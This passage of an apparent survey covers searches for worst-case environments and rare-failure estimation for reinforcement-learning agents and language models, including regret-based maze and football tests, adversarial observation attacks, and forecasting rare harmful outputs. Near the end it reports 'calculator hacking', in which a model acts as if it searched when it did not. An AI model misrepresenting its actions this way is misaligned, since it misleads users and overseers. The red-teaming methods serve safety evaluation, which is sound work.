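Removing walls makes the result much easier to interpret. A maze with only a few walls should be easy for a competent navigator, so an agent that fails there must have high regret, even if nobody has calculated the best possible return. We can't conclude the same from a low return in the spread-out harvesting world, because the best possible return there may also be low.

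Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different network architectures. The cause is therefore more likely to be something the agents share than an accident of one network's initial weights, which would be unlikely to make other networks fail in the same mazes.

The training data may explain why different agents share a weakness. If a generator nearly always produces mazes full of walls, agents get little practice in open spaces, whatever their architecture. Ruderman and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether the usual distribution of mazes contains biases that lead agents to fail. But agents that learn the same task may also share a reward, a training algorithm and a narrow field of view, and any of these could cause the weakness.

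An evaluator could test the explanation by training the same architecture on mazes that include many sparse ones. If the new agent doesn't have these failures but an agent trained on the original mazes still does, the training data is the likely cause. If the new agent has them too, something else must be responsible.

Even then, the evaluator would not know what the agents believe about mazes. They might act as if there were walls beyond their view and search for a way around them, or the network might produce arbitrary actions when it receives images unlike any in training. Either could make an agent wander around an open room, but only the first would count as having a mistaken prior.

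### Worlds that no agent could handle

A search for the lowest return doesn't favor simple mazes, so finding them is fortunate. Dennis and colleagues found that an adversary rewarded only for lowering an agent's return tends to build mazes with unreachable goals. An evaluator can discard mazes that have no path to the goal, but this doesn't remove mazes that are so long that every agent gets a low return.

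Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by limiting the adversary. They give the example of a narrow bridge. In an open field, an adversary can disturb an agent's movements or observations and leave it time to recover, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make crossing impossible for any policy. A single limit on disturbance strength is therefore either too loose for the bridge or too strict for the field.

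Schott and colleagues limit how much of the achievable return an attack can destroy. Suppose the best policy can get a return of 0.9 without an attack and 0.1 under the worst attack. With a parameter α of 0.5, the adversary may use only attacks that leave at least half of this gap achievable, so the best policy must still be able to get 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The rule applies in every state, so the adversary must use weaker attacks on the bridge than in the field. They developed the rule for training, but an evaluator could use it to define an environment class for a fixed agent.

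Most later searches score regret instead, estimated by running a second policy in the same world, so impossible mazes no longer stand out.

Regret also favours simple worlds if the agent gets more reward for finishing sooner. Suppose an agent fails in both a short maze and a long one, while a reference policy gets 0.9 in the short maze and 0.5 in the long one. The agent's return is equally low in both mazes, but its estimated regret is higher in the short one, at 0.9 against 0.5. Dennis and colleagues point out that this leads their adversary to build the easiest mazes that the agent can't solve, which suits their aim of teaching it gradually. Short mazes also help an evaluator, because the cause of a failure is usually easier to see in them.

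To reduce noise in training, Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by comparing the second agent's best run with the first agent's average run. An evaluator who used this formula would find regret where there is none. For example, if a policy succeeds half the time, the best of four runs is a success with probability 15/16, so comparing the policy with itself would give an average gap of about 0.44. Comparing averages is safer for a fixed agent.

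*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) applies a similar comparison to motion planners, the programs that choose a self-driving car's path. A planner's regret is a frozen reference planner's score minus the planner's own score when both face the same attack in the same traffic scene. In training, subtracting the reference's score reduces the variation that comes from some scenes being harder than others. It does not change which adjustments to the planner are best on average, because the planner cannot affect the reference's score.

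When the planner is fixed and the search chooses the scene, however, the subtraction can change the answer. Here is an invented example.

| Scene | Reference planner | Planner under test | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging in heavy fog | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Turning at an empty junction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An engineer should look first at the empty junction, where the agent's regret is highest. The agent's return is lowest in the fog, but the reference planner struggles there too.

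### An archive of football mistakes

A search for a single worst world often returns many versions of the same failure. If a racing agent always crashes at hairpin bends, the search will drift towards tracks with hairpins, and the evaluator may never discover that the agent also crashes on long straights. Quality-diversity methods address this by searching for a varied collection of high-scoring worlds.

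The best-known of these methods is MAP-Elites. The evaluator picks a few features of the worlds, such as the number of walls and the distance to the goal, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell of the grid keeps only the highest-scoring world found so far with those features. The whole grid is called the archive, and the search fills it as follows:

1. put some random worlds into their cells
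2. pick a world from the archive and change it slightly
3. run the agent in the new world and calculate its score
4. find the new world's cell, and store the world there if the cell is empty or holds a world with a lower score
5. go back to step 2

The search keeps a world with a modest score if it is the best in its cell, and a small change to that world may later produce a much higher score in another cell. A search that kept only the highest-scoring world overall would have discarded the modest one.

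Samvelyan and colleagues used this approach in MADRID, their system for testing teams of agents. They tested it on TiZero, which had learned eleven-a-side football over 45 days of large-scale training and was the strongest program at this version of the game. MADRID varied the starting positions of the players and the ball and scored each arrangement by TiZero's estimated regret.

The archive divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, with a separate set of cells for each of 51 reference policies, or 8,160 cells in total. The reference policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. TiZero was better than all of them from random starting positions.

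For each starting position, MADRID ran two kinds of game, each lasting at most 128 steps instead of the usual 3,000. In one, the reference policy controlled the first team and TiZero controlled the second. In the other, TiZero controlled both. The result was 1 if the first team scored, −1 if it conceded and 0 if neither happened. The estimated regret was the reference's result minus TiZero's, averaged over four repetitions.

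The maximum possible regret is therefore 2, reached when the reference scores from a position where TiZero would concede. One position in the archive had a regret of 1.75. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero, and the references scored about 70% of the time. But the average regret from random positions was slightly below zero, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown only that TiZero was the better player.

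Samvelyan and colleagues also tried filling an archive with new random positions instead of altering stored ones. This did as well as MADRID at first but then fell behind, which shows that altering stored positions helped MADRID find worse ones.

They then watched the games with the highest regret. The table gives some of the mistakes they found.

| Situation | What TiZero did | What a reference policy did |
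|---|---|---|
| A teammate is offside | Passed to the teammate and gave away a free kick | Ran towards the goal and scored |
| A counterattack is possible | Shot into its own goal | Counterattacked, often scoring |
| The angle to the goal is narrow | Shot anyway, and the goalkeeper blocked it | Moved to a better position first |
| A teammate has a better chance | Kept the ball and shot | Passed to the teammate, who scored |
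| Only the goalkeeper is in the way | Shot while sprinting and often missed | Stopped sprinting before shooting |
| There is time for a quick shot | Hesitated until it lost the ball | Shot immediately |

Most of these failures happened close to the opponent's goal, where regret was highest on average. They are much more informative than the worst harvesting world, because in each case another policy did better from the same position. The videos also show what the better policy did differently.

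It is less clear why TiZero made these mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues take the offside passes as a sign that it lacks a deep understanding of the rules. But MADRID places players at random, so TiZero might handle offside well in ordinary play and fail only when attackers start in positions they would rarely reach in a normal match. Starting some games from offside positions taken from real matches would help to distinguish these explanations.

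The evidence for another habit is stronger. TiZero's players sprint all the time, which explains both the missed shots in front of the goalkeeper and their poor defending against an opponent who moves slowly with the ball. In one example, three defenders failed to stop a player who walked past them and scored. The evaluator can observe the sprinting directly, without attributing any belief to the policy.

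The slow-moving opponent also shows that regret can attribute a weakness to the wrong team. TiZero plays the second team in both kinds of game, so a reference policy can score highly by exploiting TiZero's poor defence. The formula counts this as regret for the first team, because TiZero could have attacked the same way and didn't. But the more important weakness may be TiZero's defence, and the evaluator can see that only by watching the game.

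### When regret is only a lower bound

Like any estimate based on a set of reference policies, MADRID's is only a lower bound on the true regret, and only if the four repetitions are representative. A low estimate may mean that TiZero played well or that all 51 references share its weakness. Shared weaknesses are quite likely because 48 of the references are earlier versions of TiZero. For example, if neither TiZero nor its earlier versions learned to shoot from a distance, only a comparison with the three bots could reveal it.

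The choice of reference also affects how much regret the search finds. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger regrets than early ones, and the simple bots exposed about as much regret as versions from the middle of training. A reference therefore needs enough skill to exploit the agent's mistakes.

In a small world without randomness, an evaluator does not need reference policies. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) built mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates. A breadth-first search tries all sequences of actions, from shortest to longest, until one reaches the goal. This gives the exact minimum number of actions from any situation and shows whether the maze is solvable.

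The same calculation can measure progress in an unfinished attempt. If a maze takes 40 actions from the start and the agent stops when it still needs 30, its progress is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. Picking up the right key counts as progress because it reduces the number of actions remaining. An agent that stops next to the goal but behind a locked door may have made very little progress.

Guruprasad and colleagues selected 50 mazes in advance instead of searching for the worst ones, and tested three models that take images and text as input: Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B. The models solved 6 of 150 episodes, and none of the 105 that had a switch and a gate. In 38 of those 105, the model stood on a working switch, where one more action would have opened the gate.

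Every maze could be solved, but the calculated minimum number of actions assumes that the agent knows what a switch does, and nobody had told the models. Regret measured against this minimum is the stricter kind from the corridor example. Even a perfect reasoner would have to use some actions to find out how the objects work, although the limit of three times the minimum left some room for this.

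The models also did much better when they received a text description of the current state along with the image. On 15 other mazes, they solved 27 of 45 episodes with both and 5 with the image alone. Guruprasad and colleagues used images alone in the main test because they wanted the models to work out the effects of their actions by comparing pictures. The 6 solves in that test therefore don't measure how well the models plan separately from how well they read images.

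### Reducing the number of simulations

These searches can be slow. Each MADRID run of 5,000 rounds took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor and ten ordinary processors, and there were three runs for each of the 51 references. Training a second network, called a surrogate, to predict how the agent will behave in a new world can save time. The search can then examine thousands of worlds with the surrogate and simulate only the promising ones.

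*Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this method called DSAGE. It first fills an archive using only the surrogate's predictions. It then takes worlds from different parts of that archive, runs the real agent in them, and adds the results to a second archive, which holds only worlds the agent has been run in. It retrains the surrogate on the new results and repeats the process.

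Two refinements proved important. First, the surrogate predicts how often the agent will visit each square of the world, and uses this to predict overall results such as the length of the agent's path. Second, DSAGE simulates only a sample of the worlds in the predicted archive, which allowed about 220 rounds of retraining in the maze experiment instead of six or seven.

Bhatt and colleagues tested DSAGE on mazes and on levels of a game based on *Super Mario*. They counted how many worlds each method had to simulate to build an archive of a given quality, measured as the total score of its filled cells.

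| Method | Mazes simulated | Mario levels simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Archive search without a surrogate | 100,000 | 5,760 |
| Surrogate without the two refinements | 85,329 | 10,000 |
| DSAGE | 33,930 | 2,464 |

A poor surrogate can thus be worse than none, as it was for the Mario levels. Even DSAGE's predicted path lengths in mazes were wrong by 97 steps on average, on a scale that runs to 648. Such errors can make the search miss interesting worlds, but they can't create false failures, because a world enters the final archive only after a real simulation.

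DSAGE also differs from the other searches in what it maximises. In the maze experiment, a maze scored 1 if it was solvable and 0 if it was not, however well the agent did. DSAGE sorted the mazes into cells by their number of walls and by the agent's performance, measured as its average path length over 50 runs. The archive therefore contained the agent's best and worst mazes and many in between, and an evaluator could compare easy and hard mazes with the same number of walls.

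The agent in these mazes was trained with ACCEL, which uses regret to choose suitably difficult training mazes. DSAGE still found a maze with very few walls in which the agent got stuck in the upper half and ran out of time. The same agent reached the goal in another maze that was cluttered with walls and dead ends. Ruderman and colleagues found a similar pattern, although this agent moved through a flat grid and was trained differently. The number of walls is evidently a poor guide to a maze's difficulty for a trained agent.

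Newer work tries to make archive searches more efficient or to choose better features. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, asked whether a search should favour certain members of the archive when it picks one to alter. In experiments with a simulated arm and two walking robots, they identified signals that predict whether a new entry will stay in the archive for many generations. A moderate preference for members with the strongest signals worked only as well as picking at random, as MAP-Elites does, and a strong preference made the archive worse.

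*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) tests models that control robots using images and written instructions. Its method, Q-DEG, searches for environments in which the robot often fails. The cells of its archive divide up the possible values of an embedding, a list of numbers from the robot's policy, rather than visible features such as an object's position. CMA-ES proposes the environments, and if a batch brings no improvement, the search restarts from the environment with the highest failure rate in one of the filled cells.

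This spares the evaluator from guessing which features matter. It can also keep two failures that look alike to a person but have different embeddings, which a grid of visible features might put in the same cell. But the cells are harder to interpret. A cell's position in MADRID's archive shows where the ball was on the pitch. Cells in Q-DEG's archive have no such label, so someone has to examine the environments to find out what they have in common.

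## From a found failure to a failure rate

A search may find a track on which a driving agent always crashes, but this does not show how often the agent will crash, because it may meet such tracks every day or never. To get a failure rate, the evaluator has to specify a distribution of environments and estimate the probability that the agent fails in an environment drawn from it.

The simplest method is to draw environments at random and count the failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The chance of seeing no fall in N random episodes is (1 − 1/110,000)ᴺ.

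| Random episodes | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 110,000 | 37% |
| 220,000 | 14% |
| 330,000 | 5% |

A 95% chance of seeing even one fall therefore takes about 330,000 episodes, which is more than the agent needed for its training.

If N random episodes produce no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that its cars crash less often than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash.

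A guided search that finds no failure doesn't support even this calculation, because it did not draw its environments at random.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues use fewer episodes by running the agent mainly where it is likely to fail. They train a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability f(x) that the agent fails from a starting condition x. In their driving task, x is the shape of a track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, x is a standing pose, and the agent fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres.

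The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough data for training such a predictor, since 300,000 humanoid episodes would contain only about three falls. Uesato and colleagues instead use records from the agent's training, when earlier and weaker versions failed more often. The predictor's input includes how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training method was adding to the actions. The evaluator can then use the predictor to estimate the failure probability of the final version without noise.

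To find a failure, the evaluator draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the agent only on the track or pose with the highest predicted failure probability. The evaluator repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. The table gives medians over five agents for each task.

| Task | Episodes to a failure, random testing | Episodes to a failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
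| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The search saved less time because the predictor takes time to train. With training time included, the guided search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues also replayed the poses from which the humanoid had fallen during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce a fall. For one agent, none of the old poses produced a fall, although the agent still fell from others. A developer who retests only known failures can therefore find no failures in an agent that is still unsafe.

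### Weighting the failures

The humanoid fell about once in 33 guided episodes, which overstates its failure rate because the search chose dangerous poses. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures in environments that the test made more common than they really are.

Suppose 1% of tracks have hairpin bends, and a driving agent crashes in 1% of its runs on those tracks and never on others. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator runs 2,000 tests, half of them on hairpin tracks, and sees about ten crashes. Hairpin tracks were 50 times more common in the test than in the real distribution, so each crash counts as 1/50 of a crash. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 1/50 ÷ 2,000, which is 1 in 10,000. Random testing would probably have produced no crashes in 2,000 runs.

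In general, if p(x) is the probability of x under the stated distribution and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from n runs is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)] × cₜ,

where cₜ is 1 if the agent failed in run t and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased: its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure rate. The only condition is that the test must have some chance of including every environment in which the agent could fail.

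The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. Uesato and colleagues prove that it varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where f is the true failure probability. Relative to p, q should thus favor a world in which the agent always fails 10 times as much as one in which it fails 1% of the time, not 100 times. Sampling in proportion to p(x) × f(x) would make failures in the safer worlds very rare and give each one a very large weight. If the agent has some chance of failing in every world, this estimate would be exactly as noisy as one from random testing.

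The evaluator draws an environment x from the ordinary distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predictor's estimate of the failure probability. If that estimate is 4%, for example, the evaluator keeps the environment 20% of the time, and a failure there counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The evaluator averages these counts over all runs and multiplies the result by the average of √f over a large number of random environments. Computing the average of √f requires only the predictor, so it needs no further episodes.

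Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needs for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. For driving, the guided method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure the agent has.

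The guided method also helped choose among 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The guided method selected a version that was more than three times as reliable as a random pick from those 36. Taking the last version would not have worked well, because reliability went up and down during training.

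### If the final agent fails in new ways

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways, though not necessarily equally often. If the predicted probabilities are all ten times too high, the test still chooses environments in the same proportions, and the estimate doesn't change.

The estimate becomes unreliable if the final agent has a weakness that its earlier versions did not show. Suppose half of the humanoid's falls start from poses that the predictor rates as dangerous and half from poses that it rates as almost perfectly safe. Most tests would include very few of the "safe" poses and miss those falls, so the estimate would be about half the true rate. Occasionally a test would include one of those falls, and its large weight would push the estimate far too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but an evaluator usually runs the test once.

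Uesato and colleagues mention some protections. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure, and the humanoid predictor gives higher failure probabilities to unfamiliar poses. The evaluator can also run random tests alongside the guided ones and rely on the random results if they include several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But random tests are least likely to help when failures are very rare, which is when the evaluator most needs the guided method.

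Even a perfect estimate applies only to the stated distribution. The humanoid's starting poses came from recordings of another trained agent, and Uesato and colleagues left out every recording that ended in a fall. The failure rate could be much higher from poses in the excluded recordings.

### Extreme scores are partly luck

A search for the worst world also tends to exaggerate how bad that world is, an effect called selection noise. Suppose an agent has a true expected return of exactly 0.5 in each of 1,000 worlds, and the evaluator measures each return with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest measured score will be about 0.18 and the highest about 0.82. The evaluator seems to have found a terrible world and an excellent one, although the agent does equally well in all of them.

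The remedy is to run the agent again in the selected worlds and report only the new scores, which would be close to 0.5 in this example. Averaging the new scores with the old ones would keep part of the error, and using the old ones alone is a form of circular analysis. Running four times as many episodes in every world from the start would halve the errors, but the lowest score would still be about 0.34.

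If the worlds do differ, the selected world is usually worse than average, but by less than it appears. For example, if the true returns also vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about half of the lowest world's apparent shortfall is noise.

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds a second measurement into its search. It first tries many candidate attacks on an agent in short tests, then runs the most promising ones for more episodes, because selection noise distorts their results the most.

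### A worst case depends on the search

Selection noise makes an agent look worse than it is, but a weak search has the opposite effect. Researchers have measured how large this second effect can be, using experiments in which an adversary slightly alters what the agent observes at each step, within a fixed limit. Each way of altering the observations can be treated as a different environment.

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) exposed agents to six such adversaries. One agent controlled Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives that agent's average return with no adversary and with four of the six.

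| Adversary | How it chooses the alterations | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5,381 |
| Random noise | At random | 5,329 |
| Robust SARSA | Learns to predict the agent's return and lowers the prediction | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | Trains a second policy to choose false observations | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | Trains a second policy to choose bad actions, then alters the observations to cause them | −3,107 |

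An evaluator who tried only random noise would conclude that small errors in observation hardly matter to this agent. SA-RL is sometimes a stronger adversary than PA-AD. Against an agent that controlled a one-legged hopping robot, SA-RL reduced the return to 79, while PA-AD reduced it only to 823.

The strength of a learned adversary also depends on settings such as its learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. They trained agents with six defences and found that the PA-AD settings that did the most damage against one defence were often ineffective against another. In a walking task, the lowest return of agents trained with one of the defences was 4,701 against SA-RL but 1,624 against Robust SARSA. For another defence,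 SA-RL was the strongest of the three attacks.

A better search can therefore change the result without any change in the agent. Guo and colleagues attacked agents trained to play 26 Atari games. An existing search method that learns from feedback reduced the agents' reward by an average of 0.497 on a normalised scale, and WMAttack reduced it by 1.034. Both methods had the same range of possible attacks and evaluation budget, but WMAttack took about 37% more time.

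A worst-case score should therefore come with a description of the search, including the adversaries, the settings tried and the number of episodes. When comparing two agents, the evaluator needs to tune the search separately for each. Otherwise one agent may seem safer only because the adversary's settings were poorly chosen for it.

### Averaging over the worst cases

An alternative to the single worst score is a tail average, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR. The evaluator chooses a fraction α and averages the agent's returns over the worst α of cases. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.01, this is the average of the ten lowest returns. A tail average depends less on one case than the minimum does, but it still reflects failures that an ordinary average would hide.

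Andam and colleagues recommend a small α when rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one otherwise. The choice of α can change which agent looks best. In their walking task, agents trained with their method did better than those trained with an older one when α was at most 0.02, and worse when α was larger.

Selection noise affects tail averages too. In the example with 1,000 identical worlds, the ten lowest scores would average about 0.24, so the evaluator should measure those ten worlds again.

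The meaning of a tail average also depends on which cases are included. Andam and colleagues average over the attackers in their test, and the worst 1% of those don't représent the worst 1% of situations in actual use. Adding a thousand weak attackers would improve the tail average without making the agent any safer. To interpret the tail average as a risk, the evaluator needs cases drawn from the distribution the agent will face, just as for a failure rate.

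### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model that answers billions of queries will show some behaviours that never appeared in a test of a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such behaviours from small tests. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Even a query that the model almost always refuses may have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

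Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line and extend it to the larger number of queries expected in use.

In the invented example below, the evaluator measured the first two rows and forecast the other two. On the fitted line, −log p falls by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

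| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model seem safe to release.

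Risk can be serious even if every query has a low elicitation probability. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution changes, for instance because attackers learn which queries work. They also point out that directly optimising a query to cause a behaviour can mislead, either by finding a query so unusual that nobody would ever send it or by missing a common one because the search covered the wrong kinds of query.

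### Measuring the probabilities

Finding each query's elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five language models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely response. When 10,000 random responses to each request were sampled, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

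Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the model directly. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely, sample responses from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it. The unsafe version plays a similar role to Uesato and colleagues' weaker agents and has the same limitation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original model's failures, the weights can become so large that the estimate is unreliable, even when the test has found many other failures.

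Newer methods are designed to avoid using a second model or to estimate the probability of even rarer events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and concentrates on partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion and breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be broken into six steps that each have a probability of one in ten.

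A precise estimate for one query may be a poor predictor for similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword the requests without trying to make harmful answers more likely. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. But estimates for 30% of the reworded requests accurately predicted the highest probabilities among the other 70%, because both groups came from the same distribution.

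### Checking predictions against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared failure rates predicted before a model's release with the rates recorded afterwards. To make the predictions, they took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. Another language model checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, it checked real conversations with the new model in the same way.

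They also looked at OpenAI's usual tests for forbidden content, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and so are comparable to the worst worlds found by a search. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, results on these hard prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while results on the random conversations did so 92% of the time. A model may improve on prompts known to cause trouble without misbehaving less often elsewhere, much as the humanoid agent learned to handle its old poses but still fell from new ones.

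The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of them barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

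Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how tools responded, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A driving simulator could have the same problem, since even a perfect estimate of a car's crash rate in the simulator may be wrong for real roads.

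In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the comparison with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were still within about a factor of three on average for recent models. But the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks, which were largely missing from the older conversations.

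This method is unlikely to find very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. This would not help with failures that arise only when people use a new model in ways they never used the old one.

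## Experiments with human participants

An evaluator can run a simulated driver hundreds of thousands of times from the same starting state. People get tired, have to be paid and remember the last test, so researchers cannot run the search on them directly. Instead, they record people's choices in some environments, fit a model to those choices, and use the model to search for extreme environments. Then they test new people in those environments. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* follows these steps for an investment game and notes that researchers can use the data from the final test to refit the model and search again.

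The model is usually a small recurrent neural network. After each choice and its outcome, it updates a few internal numbers and uses them to compute a probability for the next choice. These numbers have no meaning assigned in advance, unlike the parameters fitted in inverse rational control, which represent particular beliefs and costs. The network can therefore reproduce habits that no researcher thought of, but its numbers don't directly show what people believe.

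A model that predicts recorded choices well can still be a poor substitute for people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives the example of a rule that repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability, applied to a task in which the better of two options changes partway through. The rule predicts people's choices reasonably well because it is given each person's previous choice, and people often repeat their choices. But the rule ignores rewards, so when it runs on its own it never reacts to the change. If a search used this rule in place of people, every arrangement of rewards would seem to work equally well.

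### Predicting a hidden coin

Godara and colleagues asked people to predict 50 binary outcomes, one at a time, in a game about a coin. The participants knew how to enter a prediction and how accuracy affected their pay, but not how the game produced the outcomes.

The outcomes came from a two-state hidden Markov model, which works like a machine with two coins. On each trial, the machine flips one coin and shows only the result. It then keeps that coin or switches to the other. Four numbers define the environment: each coin's probability of landing heads, and the probability of switching away from each coin. If one coin always lands heads, the other always lands tails, and the machine switches after every trial, the outcomes alternate perfectly. If the machine instead switches these coins 5% of the time, the outcomes come in runs that last 20 trials on average.

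The experiment began with 100 people who predicted independent flips of a single coin. Godara and colleagues fitted a network with seven internal units to their predictions, then searched for the environment, defined by four numbers, that gave this network the highest regret. They tested 100 new people in that environment, refitted the network to all the data so far and searched again, until they had found five environments.

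The "ideal learner" in the regret calculation knows that there are two coins but not the four numbers. It guesses heads only as often as it thinks heads will come up, so it is not the best possible predictor. Once it knows that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, it is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials, whereas someone who always guessed heads would be right in 80%. This gap almost disappears when the outcomes are nearly certain, which may be one reason the search favoured near-deterministic environments.

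The table lists the five environments in the order in which the search found them, with invented examples.

| Environment | Example | A strategy that fails there |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect alternation | 0101010101 | Tracking only how often each outcome occurs |
| Every second outcome is predictable, the others are random | 0100010100 | Always expecting the opposite of the last outcome |
| Long runs with rare switches | 0000001111 | Expecting regular alternation |
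| One usual outcome with rare "oddballs" | 1111011111 | Treating every change as the start of a new run |
| The second environment with 0 and 1 exchanged | 1011101011 | Always expecting the opposite of the last outcome |

The first environment was an alternating sequence because the network had been trained only on data from people predicting a single coin, where the only thing to learn is how often it lands heads. Half the outcomes in an alternating sequence are heads, so a predictor that tracks only frequency does no better than chance, while one that notices the pattern gets almost everything right. Each later environment defeated strategies that had worked in earlier ones. By the fifth, the search was returning a mirror image of an environment it had already found, so Godara and colleagues considered it to have converged.

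### The model's assumptions and the people's

People did better than the fitted network predicted in all five environments, so the extremes revealed more about the network's assumptions than about people's. An evaluator who stopped after the first search might have reported that people cannot see alternation, when the network had never been trained on people's responses to it.

Godara and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people have strategies the network had not yet captured. Part of the gap could also be selection noise, because the search favours environments where the predicted regret happens to be too high. Such noise can't fully explain the gap for alternation, where the network clearly fails to capture how people behave, but it could contribute to the gap in the later environments.

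People still did much worse than the ideal learner in these environments, although this doesn't show that they held false beliefs about the coin. The ideal learner started with the right kind of model and a prior that favoured near-deterministic outcomes, which gave it an advantage in the environments the search tended to select. Godara and colleagues also excluded nobody from the analysis, so some of the shortfall may come from people who weren't paying attention.

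### Comparison with random environments

To test whether the search was worthwhile, Godara and colleagues tested another 800 people in eight environments with randomly chosen numbers, bringing the total to 1,400 people, with 100 in each of 14 environments. They then fitted networks to the single-coin data plus data from five of the eight random environments, using ten different selections, and compared these networks with the one fitted to the five environments from the search.

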